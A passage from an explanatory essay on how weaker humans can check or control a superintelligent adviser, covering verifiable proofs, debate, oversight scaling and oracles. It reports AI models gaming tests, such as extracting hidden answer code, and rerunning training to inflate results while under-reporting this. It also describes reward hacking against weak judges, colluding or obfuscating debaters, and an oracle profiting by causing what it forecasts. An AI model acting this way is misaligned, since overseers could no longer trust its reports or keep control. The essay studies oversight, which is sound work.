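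Advice that goes against an adviser's suspected interest is also more credible. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the listener doesn't know whether the adviser is biased towards high numbers. An unbiased adviser can then convey low enough numbers exactly. Similarly, if people suspect that a system wants more computing power, they have more reason to believe it when it recommends building fewer data centres. But a patient adviser could give such advice to win trust it planned to use later.

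### Records, costs and checkable claims

An adviser that wants people to keep consulting it has a reason to be honest. Suppose it values each year of consultation at 1 unit, and the relationship has a 95% chance of continuing each year. Future consultations are then worth 0.95/0.05, or 19 units. If any lie would end the relationship, the adviser would lie only for a gain of more than 19 units. If people caught only half of its lies, a gain of about 9.5 would be enough. Repeated consultation therefore works well for keeping routine advice honest, but badly for a decision that would give the adviser lasting power, because it would then no longer need anyone's trust.

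A scored record also helps listeners who can't work out how a dishonest adviser would behave. If 150 of an adviser's last 200 convincing recommendations turned out well, listeners can estimate a 75% chance that the next one of the same kind will too, without knowing anything about the adviser's aims. But the estimate fails if the adviser treats the next case differently.

Costly signals can be evidence even without a long record. Sobel's example is a warranty, which costs less to offer if a firm's products are good. Suppose a developer charges $20 million for a plan and promises to pay $100 million if it fails. If good plans fail 5% of the time and bad ones 50%, the developer expects to make $15 million on a good plan and lose $30 million on a bad one, so it would offer the warranty only if it believed the plan was good. However, the warranty shows only what the developer believes, and the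 system might have misled the developer too. It is much less clear what a superintelligence would count as a loss.

A speaker may also have a reason to avoid lying itself, such as the risk of punishment or a dislike of dishonesty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) places such cases between cheap talk and claims that the listener can verify.

When listeners can verify an adviser's claims, they can also learn from its silence. Suppose several advisers have each tested a plan, and each can publish or withhold its result but can't falsify it. The one with the best result will publish. Listeners will then assume that those who stay silent have worse results, so the one with the second-best result will publish too, and so on down to the worst. Sobel credits this argument to Grossman and Milgrom. The argument requires listeners to know what evidence an adviser could have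 shown them. With a superintelligence they often wouldn't know, but they could ask it to run a test they understand and treat a refusal as a bad sign.

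## Which advice can be checked by people who could not have produced it?

People who can check a piece of advice directly don't need to know much about the adviser's aims. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, because the smaller factor is 83. Someone who is told that the answer is 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication, even if the source is dishonest. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number using computing equivalent to about 2,700 years on one processor core, and a laptop can confirm their answer in a fraction of a second.

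Computer scientists call a large class of such questions NP. It contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in a reasonable time. ("Reasonable" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.) "Can this hospital cover every shift with 40 nurses?" is in NP, because a working rota is a certificate. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in a reasonable time without a certificate. Most experts think P is smaller than NP, but nobody has proved it. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if P and NP were equal, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long.

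For problems in NP, only "yes" answers are guaranteed to have a short proof that can be checked quickly. A rota proves that 40 nurses are enough, but there may be no short proof that 39 are too few. An adviser could therefore prove that its plan works but have no short proof that a cheaper one doesn't exist.

### Questioning an adviser that may be lying

Interactive proofs, which computer scientists introduced in the 1980s, can settle many claims that have no known certificate. A weak verifier asks a powerful prover a series of partly random questions. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and a dishonest prover has almost no chance of convincing it of a false one.

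For a small example, suppose a city is deciding whether to build a dam (x), build a levee (y) and move a road (z), where 1 means yes and 0 means no. It must build the dam or the levee or both, and if it builds the dam it must move the road. Four of the eight combinations obey these rules, but the adviser claims that five do. The formula

g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x + xz)

equals 1 for every permitted combination and 0 for the rest, so the adviser is making a claim about the sum of g over all eight. The two sides do the arithmetic with remainders after division by 101, which lets them put in numbers other than 0 and 1.

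1. The listener asks for a formula in x alone that gives the sum over both values of y and z. The true one is 2 + x − x², which gives 2 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, a total of 4. The adviser needs a total of 5, so it has to send a false formula, such as 2 + 2x − x².
2. The listener picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 10. The false formula gives 23 (−78 + 101), while the true one gives 13. The adviser must now defend the claim that the sum for x = 10 is 23.
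3. They repeat these steps for y and then for z. Each time the adviser has to send another false formula to support the last one.
4. The listener now has random values for x, y and z, puts them into g and compares the result with the adviser's last claim.

The listener misses the lie only if he or she happens to pick a number at which a false formula agrees with the true one. Two different quadratic formulas can agree at no more than 2 of the 101 numbers, and two different linear ones at no more than 1. The chance of missing the lie is therefore at most (2 + 1 + 1)/101, or about 4%, and the listener can make it as small as desired by using a larger prime than 101.

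With three decisions, the listener could try all eight combinations. With 300 decisions, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, but the protocol needs only 300 rounds. It can also check the claim that no combination obeys the rules, which is the claim that the sum is 0. Fortnow and three colleagues devised this method around 1990, and Adi Shamir soon extended it to every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include working out who wins many board games with a limited number of moves. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) gives the result in its usual short form, IP = PSPACE.

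Random questions work here because each answer commits the adviser to a claim that the next question tests. An adviser that knew the listener's random numbers in advance could prepare false formulas that agreed with the true ones at those numbers. In ordinary conversation the listener can't test the adviser this way, which may be why professionals who challenged a language model's analysis got only more arguments for it.

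The theory has two large limits. It assumes that the prover can work out the truth, which even a superintelligence often couldn't do for 300 decisions. It also needs an exact formula for what counts as a right answer, and no cabinet has such a formula for whether a peace treaty would hold. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, draws on this theory but is meant to work without the formula.

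### Results that experts could check in late 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of setting n yes-or-no variables to meet a list of conditions that each involve three of them. It holds that every method of solving 3-SAT needs time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. In the time the new algorithm needs, the exponent is roughly

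n × (log log n) / √(log n),

leaving out constants. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c.

OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof himself, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast".

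Experts thus gave up a long-standing conjecture within days. About two years earlier, in notes included in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch had written that two similar conjectures were widely believed. One of his reasons was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. AI-generated proofs have since refuted those two as well. Expert agreement, one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, had supported false conjectures, and the proofs corrected the mistake without anyone having to decide whether to trust the AI.

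An unreliable adviser can also be useful if its advice is easy to check. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems on 6 October, and Fortnow noted that its model had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. An adviser that succeeded so rarely on matters of war or finance would be dangerous to follow, but mathematicians can discard the failures. However, checking is easy only when a result has a formal proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third of the results came with one, so somebody has to read the arguments for the rest.

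Even the people who knew the subject best found the refutation hard to read. Ryan Williams of MIT led the outside group that examined it, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo called the first version OpenAI sent "completely unreadable" and that the group prepared a clearer one before the release. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

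The other case comes from cryptography. In 2000 the United States adopted a standard for digital signatures based on elliptic curves generated from unexplained numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a hidden weakness. The best available story, which Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts, was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds from a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise.

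Anthropic's team, using Claude, found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the time on the computer's clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda checked this by writing his own version of the procedure. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) shows that starting the generator with the time 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997 and taking the 1,842nd candidate gives the seed of the P-256 curve.

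The chance that any of the candidates would match a given seed by accident is less than one in 10³⁶. A seed is one of 2¹⁶⁰ possible numbers, and there are only about 6 × 10¹¹ candidates to try, 10,000 for each of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years. Valsorda had also published the seeds three years earlier, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, so nobody could have changed them to fit the answer.

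Nobody knows why the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, so the explanation is still incomplete. Valsorda could limit how much this matters. Even if the NSA had freely chosen any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had about 2³⁰ options, while the attack critics had described needed about 2⁷⁰. He now recommends these curves over a popular rival design. Few practitioners had been seriously worried beforehand, so accepting the answer changed little for them.

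### What a proof checker guarantees

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file, as long as the small program that checks the proof has no relevant bug. This is true however long the proof is and however intelligent its author. A teenager can understand Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. In 2026, a group of Anthropic's AI agents spent 11 days writing a formal proof of it that has about 13 million lines, and nobody has to read them all to check it.

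People do have to read the statement and its definitions. Lean defines subtraction on the whole numbers from zero up so that 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem that a city's budget minus its spending is never below zero would therefore pass the checker however much the city overspent. The formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks that Meta published in May 2026 were "riddled with errors", according to Quanta Magazine. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien separately checked the formal statement for the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that it expressed the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the paper's.

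A true statement may also be much less useful than it sounds. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a problem. The paper presenting the algorithm did not mention this threshold. A minister who heard that AI had found a fundamentally faster way to solve scheduling problems could have wasted money on it, even though the claim was true.

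A person can check a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls working through every step of a difficult manuscript as a student in 1985. When his supervisor asked for the intuition behind the proof, he "had nothing". He also says he gave up on fully understanding several famous results and trusted their authors and other readers. That trust was mostly sound but not perfect. When the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

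### Research that is hard to judge

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Fable 5 made no improvement.

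The models' own reports made both results look better than they were. Each model had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a weak method look good, and their transcripts show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report didn't mention them. If scores typically vary by 1 point from random variation, the best of ten runs of a useless method will look about 1.5 points better than the average. A reader can't correct for this without knowing how many runs there were, so Epoch AI's researchers had to check each result themselves.

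In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering, and the team found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented their data. But the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal signals, failed, and concluded that no such signals would work.

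These reviewers had spent months answering the same questions, so less prepared reviewers would probably have done worse. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which two committees at a leading AI conference judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. AI reviewers may help, since the agents' own reviewing program never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. But both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have done just as well.

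Newer models outperform the ones in both studies. Better research will be more useful, but if only an equally good researcher would notice its remaining mistakes, it will also be harder to judge.

### From proofs to value judgements

The table puts six kinds of advice in rough order, from the easiest for a weak listener to check to the hardest.

| Advice | What a weak listener can verify | What may remain unknown |
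|---|---|---|
| Proof | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement means what people think |
| Code with tests | The program gives the right results on the tests | What it does with other inputs |
| Repeated forecast | How often similar forecasts came true | Whether the next case is really similar |
| Experiment | The recommended action had the predicted effect | Rare, delayed or wider effects |
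| One-off strategy | Some of the facts and calculations behind it | What would have happened otherwise |
| Value judgement | The facts it relies on and whether it is consistent | Whether it is right |

Tests of code protect people only if the AI that writes the code can't cheat on them. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Tests can also miss a deliberate flaw. A program that misbehaves only on one particular 20-digit number would almost certainly pass a billion tests on random 20-digit numbers. A formal proof could rule this out, but someone would have to state exactly what the program should do.

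Repeated forecasts create a track record that anyone can score. If an adviser gives each of 200 events a 70% chance, about 140 should happen, and the number will seldom fall below 127 or rise above 153 by chance alone. Experiments are slower and more expensive, but they test the action itself. They can easily miss rare harms. A trial with 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of showing no cases of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000.

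Strategic advice is much harder to check. The outcome may take decades, the situation may never recur, and the choice affects which outcomes people can observe. Suppose a government is choosing between a treaty and sanctions, and its adviser secretly prefers the treaty. The adviser forecasts a 90% chance that sanctions would lead to war. If the government signs the treaty, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right, so the adviser's record doesn't suffer even if it made the number up. The government could prevent this by sometimes choosing at random, so that every forecast had some chance of being tested. That might be acceptable for deciding which towns get a new bus service first, but it is hardly acceptable when the choice could lead to war.

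A forecast can also cause the event it describes. If an adviser publicly predicts that a bank will fail, frightened depositors may withdraw their money, and the bank may then fail even if it was sound before the prediction.

People can still check parts of a strategy. A city considering a flood barrier can verify the structural calculations, test the gate-control software, look up the adviser's record on river levels and try a model of the barrier in a tank. This reduces what the city has to take on trust, but the plan's success may depend on one claim that the city can't check. If a plan needs five claims to be true, and four are certain but the fifth has a 60% chance of being true, the plan has only a 60% chance of working. A dishonest adviser would lie about something the city couldn't check.

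Value judgements come last because no later event would show that they were right. The officials whose adviser told them to destroy a dam could check the flood forecast and ask whether the adviser would say the same if their own families lived in the valley below. Neither check would settle whether they may destroy the dam. But the officials aren't at the same disadvantage here as with a proof, because the adviser would have to learn from the valley's residents what their homes mean to them, and the residents may know more about that than it does.

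## Do rival advisers help a weaker judge find the truth?

A city that can't check its adviser's plan for a flood barrier could ask an equally capable rival to look for mistakes in it. The city would then have to judge only the points on which the two disagree. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate has since become one of the main methods of scalable oversight, which aims to let weaker judges supervise more capable systems.

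### From the question to the verdict

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Two AI systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. Both may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. That system wins and the other loses, and training makes both better at winning.

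Irving and colleagues imagine two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow this one line of argument until one of them has nothing left to say, so they don't have to list every advantage of both places. The judge doesn't need to know about passports beforehand.

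Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth, and systems trained to win should become honest. People could then ask them questions without holding a debate each time.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose a dishonest debater says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. The opponent asks for the count in each half of the range. Since the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half.

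| Range | True number of primes | Liar's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 to 16 | 2 | 3 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 | 2 |
| 15 to 16 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up, and finally that 15 is 3 × 5. Forty halvings would be enough for the primes up to a trillion.

Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory. A judge working alone can settle problems in P, and a judge checking a single adviser's evidence can settle problems in NP. With perfect play on both sides, a debate of reasonable length can settle any problem in the much larger class PSPACE, as interactive proofs can. The debate could in principle end with any point that a person can judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the number of steps the judge needs to look at grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so squaring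 the size about doubles the number.

These results assume debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues call them analogies. They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge, a simple program, saw only six pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them. But the liar had to name a false digit at the start. When it could change its claim to suit the pixels, accuracy was only 74.4%.

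### When nobody can find the flaw

A dishonest debater may be able to make a false case so large that its opponent can't find the mistake. Suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. A quick test shows it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The liar says it is prime because none of ten ranges of smaller numbers contains a factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but nobody knows a feasible way to find out which. If only one is false, an honest opponent who picks a range at random will be right one time in ten. If the liar splits the chosen range into ten again each round, the opponent will pick the false claim in all five rounds only once in 100,000 debates.

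Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-argument problem in 2020, after it had appeared in debate experiments. A government could face a similar problem with an economic forecast built from thousands of assumptions, if the rival adviser was sure the conclusion was wrong but couldn't say which assumption was false.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) showed that an honest debater can win with limited computing power under a different set of rules. However, the debaters then have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, which loses much of the benefit of zooming in on one disputed point. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the zooming but change what the opponent has to do:

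1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. It doesn't have to find the false one.
3. The prover picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until a person can judge what is left. The prover gains points for errors whose direction it predicted correctly, and larger errors earn more.

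In the 600-digit number example, the estimator can say that one of the ten claims must be false and give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a true claim, for which the 90% estimate is only ten points too low. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimator's error shrinks to about one point. So the prover gains very little, and the honest estimator wins without finding the flaw.

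An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it knows the answers to all the smaller claims and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies have found effective. The claim that most studies support the drug fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable ones are flawed, so the chance that it fails is at most four times the chance that a randomly chosen favourable study is flawed. By contrast, a proof with 100 steps fails if any step is wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the proof's chance of failing could be as high as 100%.

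If the prover can't find a stable way to split a true claim, the method rejects the claim. It doesn't need stability to protect the judge from false claims, so it accepts some missed advice in order to avoid misplaced trust. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs instead. Their guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. It shows that training would reward correct answers, but a judge could still be wrong about any particular one, which is a serious limitation for a government with a single irreversible decision to make. (The main theorem in an early version contained an error, which three of the authors found and fixed.)

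### Experiments with human and AI judges

Most experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is wrong half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the AI advisers had read a science-fiction story that the judges had not. The judges chose between two answers to a question about the story, and a tool confirmed which of the advisers' quotations were genuine. The table shows human judges' accuracy in this experiment and two later ones.

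| Subject | Type of help | Without help or before it | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden story | One adviser | 60% | 78% |
| | Debate | 60% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims | One adviser | 61% | 60% |
| | Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Little-known technologies | One adviser | 51% | 49% |
| | Debate | 41% | 58% |

The large gains with the hidden story may come in large part from the quotations, which gave the judges facts they could not otherwise have known. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate did better than consultancy on all of them. But when the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little or no better than letting the judges answer alone. A superintelligence would both know more and reason better than its listeners, and these results suggest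 that debate helps more with the gap in knowledge than with the gap in reasoning.

The COVID-19 experiment tested whether debate works on people who already have strong opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half of them sceptical of the scientific consensus. A single adviser talked judges with mainstream views out of a right answer in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges also became more accurate after a debate, but improved almost as much with one adviser.

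Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran the experiment on little-known technologies, with 507 participants and a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the subject. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but final accuracy was only 58%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. That was nine points higher than with one adviser, but with about a hundred people in each condition, the difference could be due to chance.

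Combining judges' votes helped more, raising accuracy from 46% to 65% when small groups read a debate and then voted, with each vote weighted by the judge's confidence. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. The most confident 28% of judgments were right 75% of the time, so an official could act only when judges were confident, but that would leave most questions unanswered.

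AI judges would be much cheaper than people, but debate doesn't reliably help them. In the same study, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model both proposed answers and criticised them, and the weaker one judged. Debate helped in three pairs, and in all three the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

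Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation makes sense. A superintelligent critic would easily be better than its human judge at spotting wrong answers. It is much less certain that the judge could check the critic's claims, and a judge who believed them without checking would still be trusting an adviser.

### Training against a critic

These experiments all tested debate as a way to reach a verdict, but its main purpose is to train honest systems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model learned to solve mathematics problems from the approval of a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, much as Wen and colleagues' models had learned to convince people. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic that won points when the judge rejected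 a solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and training with the judge alone.

The gain was small, but a lasting peak matters more when nobody knows the right answers, because developers then can't tell when to stop training. Without a word limit, the critic in the experiment wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from making complicated points. People may have a similar weakness, since an AI's lead over expert human persuaders came mostly from the volume of its claims.

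### Judges who already know what the AI thinks

People who oversee an AI will often know which answer it prefers, and may assume it is right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They told participants the AI was right most of the time, and chose questions so that its answer was right on exactly 75% of them. People were right 55% of the time before they questioned the AI and 71% afterwards, so they would have done slightly better by always accepting its answer.

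Half the participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate when the AI was wrong, but they also followed it less when it was right, so they were not significantly more accurate overall. In a second experiment, people who researched the AI's answers online became more confident even in the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had done better than either alone. This seems to be partly because the people knew some answers that the AI did not. That advantage will shrink as AI improves, so the good results from teams of people and AI today may not last.

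### Oversight as a contest between ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the capability gap grows. They model it as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat oversight. Each has an Elo rating for its role. As in chess, an overseer whose rating in the game is D points lower wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)), or about 9% of the time if D is 400. But a gap of 400 points in general ability may produce a larger or smaller gap in a particular game. Engels and colleagues describe the relationship with a curve that has three regions:

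- **Too weak to play.** Below some level of general ability, skill at the game stays at its minimum.
- **Ability pays off.** Above that level, skill rises in a straight line. With a slope of 0.5, for example, 400 more points of general ability add 200 points of skill.
- **Nothing left to gain.** Above a second level, more ability makes no difference. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses will always draw, however intelligent they are.

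The overseer and its opponent have separate curves. A superintelligence would be easiest to oversee in games where the opponent's curve flattens early while the overseer's keeps rising.

Engels and colleagues also consider nested oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps helps only when the rules give each overseer a large enough advantage. Suppose both slopes are 1, the target is 400 points above the first overseer, and the rules give the overseer a 300-point advantage over an equally able opponent. Overseeing the target directly would succeed 36% of the time. Two steps of 200 points would each succeed 64% of the time, or 41% together, and three equal steps would succeed 38% of the time. If the rules favoured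 neither side, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

Engels and colleagues used the curves they fitted to real models to estimate the best success rates of nested oversight at a general gap of 400 points. The rate in debate was 51.7%, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. The rates were lower in Mafia (a party game with secret roles), Backdoor Code and Wargames, at 13.5%, 10.0% and 9.4%, but random play would almost never win those games.

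The estimates are rough. The models played their parts because researchers told them to, and the measure of general ability came from people's votes on chatbot answers. The gap could be much larger than 400 points for a superintelligence, and the estimated success rates generally fall as the gap grows.

### Two games of chess with lying advisers

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed building chess advisers that might secretly be trying to make the player lose. They point out that even a listener who can't judge the advice should sometimes follow it. If a prize is behind one of ten doors and only the adviser knows which, following the advice is better than guessing if the adviser is more than 10% likely to be friendly. A chess player with a reasonable position has more to lose, so they need some way to tell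 good advice from bad.

Volunteers tried a version with human advisers in 2023. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a player rated very roughly 850 had three advisers rated around 1,550. One was honest and two secretly wanted the player to lose. The opponent was a chess program that probably played at about 1,250. The player won, but afterwards assigned a 70% probability to one of the liars being the honest adviser.

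The player concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers. This worked, but the player missed some advice, such as a sacrifice from the honest adviser that looked too suspicious to accept. The liar the player trusted most planned to give good advice first and betray the player later, and thought another 15 moves might have been enough. This liar once made up a threat to the player's queen to discredit the honest adviser's move, but later analysis showed that the threat was real, so the lie may have saved the game.

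In the second game, a beginner had one honest adviser and two liars, all rated about 1,900, and lost. The honest adviser insisted that one capture was a terrible blunder, but the beginner was running out of time and made the capture anyway. The beginner was also confused by chess notation and hadn't understood that there were two liars. The beginner could follow discussion of only a move or two ahead, so the advisers mostly argued from general principles, which made it harder for the honest adviser to show why a move was good.

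The two games had different players and opponents, so they can't show that a wider skill gap helps liars. The winning player thought the result probably wouldn't hold for a larger gap, and the organiser had wanted stronger advisers. Even a 1,900-rated adviser is more than 1,000 points below the best chess engines.

### The advisers must not collude, and truth must be easier to defend

The two liars in each chess game wanted the same result, whereas in debate each system is supposed to gain only when the other loses. Training can reward them this way, but it might not make winning debates the only thing they care about. If both wanted a government to adopt a harmful plan, they could argue fiercely about details and never mention its main flaw. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge, but did not test this.

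A judge who wrongly assumes the advisers are real opponents can become far too confident. Suppose 10% of plans have a serious flaw, and a genuine critic would point out 80% of these flaws and never object to a sound plan. If this critic stays silent, the chance of a flaw falls from 10% to about 2%. But if the critic is colluding and would stay silent regardless, the chance is still 10%.

Even without collusion, the truth may not be easier to defend, and the evidence is mixed. In the experiment with the hidden story, more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, because persuasive skill helped the side with the right answer more than its opponent. But more persuasive single advisers made the judges less accurate. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth gave AI persuaders less of an advantage than it gave human ones, and suggest that this advantage may shrink further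 as AI becomes more persuasive. Their AI persuaders also had no opponent, so this doesn't contradict the result for debate.

More worryingly, Carro and colleagues found that in panels of seven copies of one model, AI judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, and judges in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

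Debate probably favors the truth most when it can end in a claim the judge can check, such as whether a quotation is genuine or whether 15 is prime. A debate about whether a treaty will prevent a war may end in two forecasts that the judge can't check, and the more persuasive adviser could then win even if it is wrong.

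## Can people stay in control of an adviser far more capable than they are?

People who believe the wrong side in a debate can still limit the damage if they can stop what follows. Control is a lasting ability to refuse, correct or stop a system. If a government can switch off its adviser in the first year, but would lose its power grid by doing so in the tenth, it has lost control, even if no law has changed. People don't need to follow the adviser's reasoning to control it, just as a passenger can pull a train's emergency brake without knowing anything about engines.

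### Advisers that only answer questions

One way to keep people in charge is to build an oracle, a superintelligence that can only answer questions. People carry out every action themselves, so they can refuse any of them. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, concludes that an oracle might be safer than an AI that is free to act, but could still be dangerous. An oracle's answers affect the world through the people who read them, which is how Vinge's prisoner escaped.

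An oracle can have a reason to influence its readers even if it cares only about accuracy. Suppose people ask for the probability that a bank will fail this year, and the oracle's penalty is the square of its error, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. A forecaster who reports the true probability p has an average penalty of

p(1 − p).

If the bank is sound and has a 5% chance of failing, the oracle's average penalty for an honest forecast is 0.0475. But suppose a forecast of 99% would frighten so many depositors that the bank would fail 99% of the time. The average penalty for that forecast would be only 0.0099, so the oracle scores better by causing the failure.

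Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs to remove such incentives. One of them, the counterfactual oracle, chooses its answer as if nobody would read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that a subsystem occasionally produces an "erasure event", which hides the answer from the users. The oracle earns its reward only for these unread answers, which a program scores against what later happens. A forecast that nobody reads can't frighten depositors, so the oracle's best answer about the bank is 5%. It has to choose each answer before it knows whether people will see it, so it gives them 5% too. According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the oracle's incentive to influence the actual world vanishes because that world no longer affects its reward.

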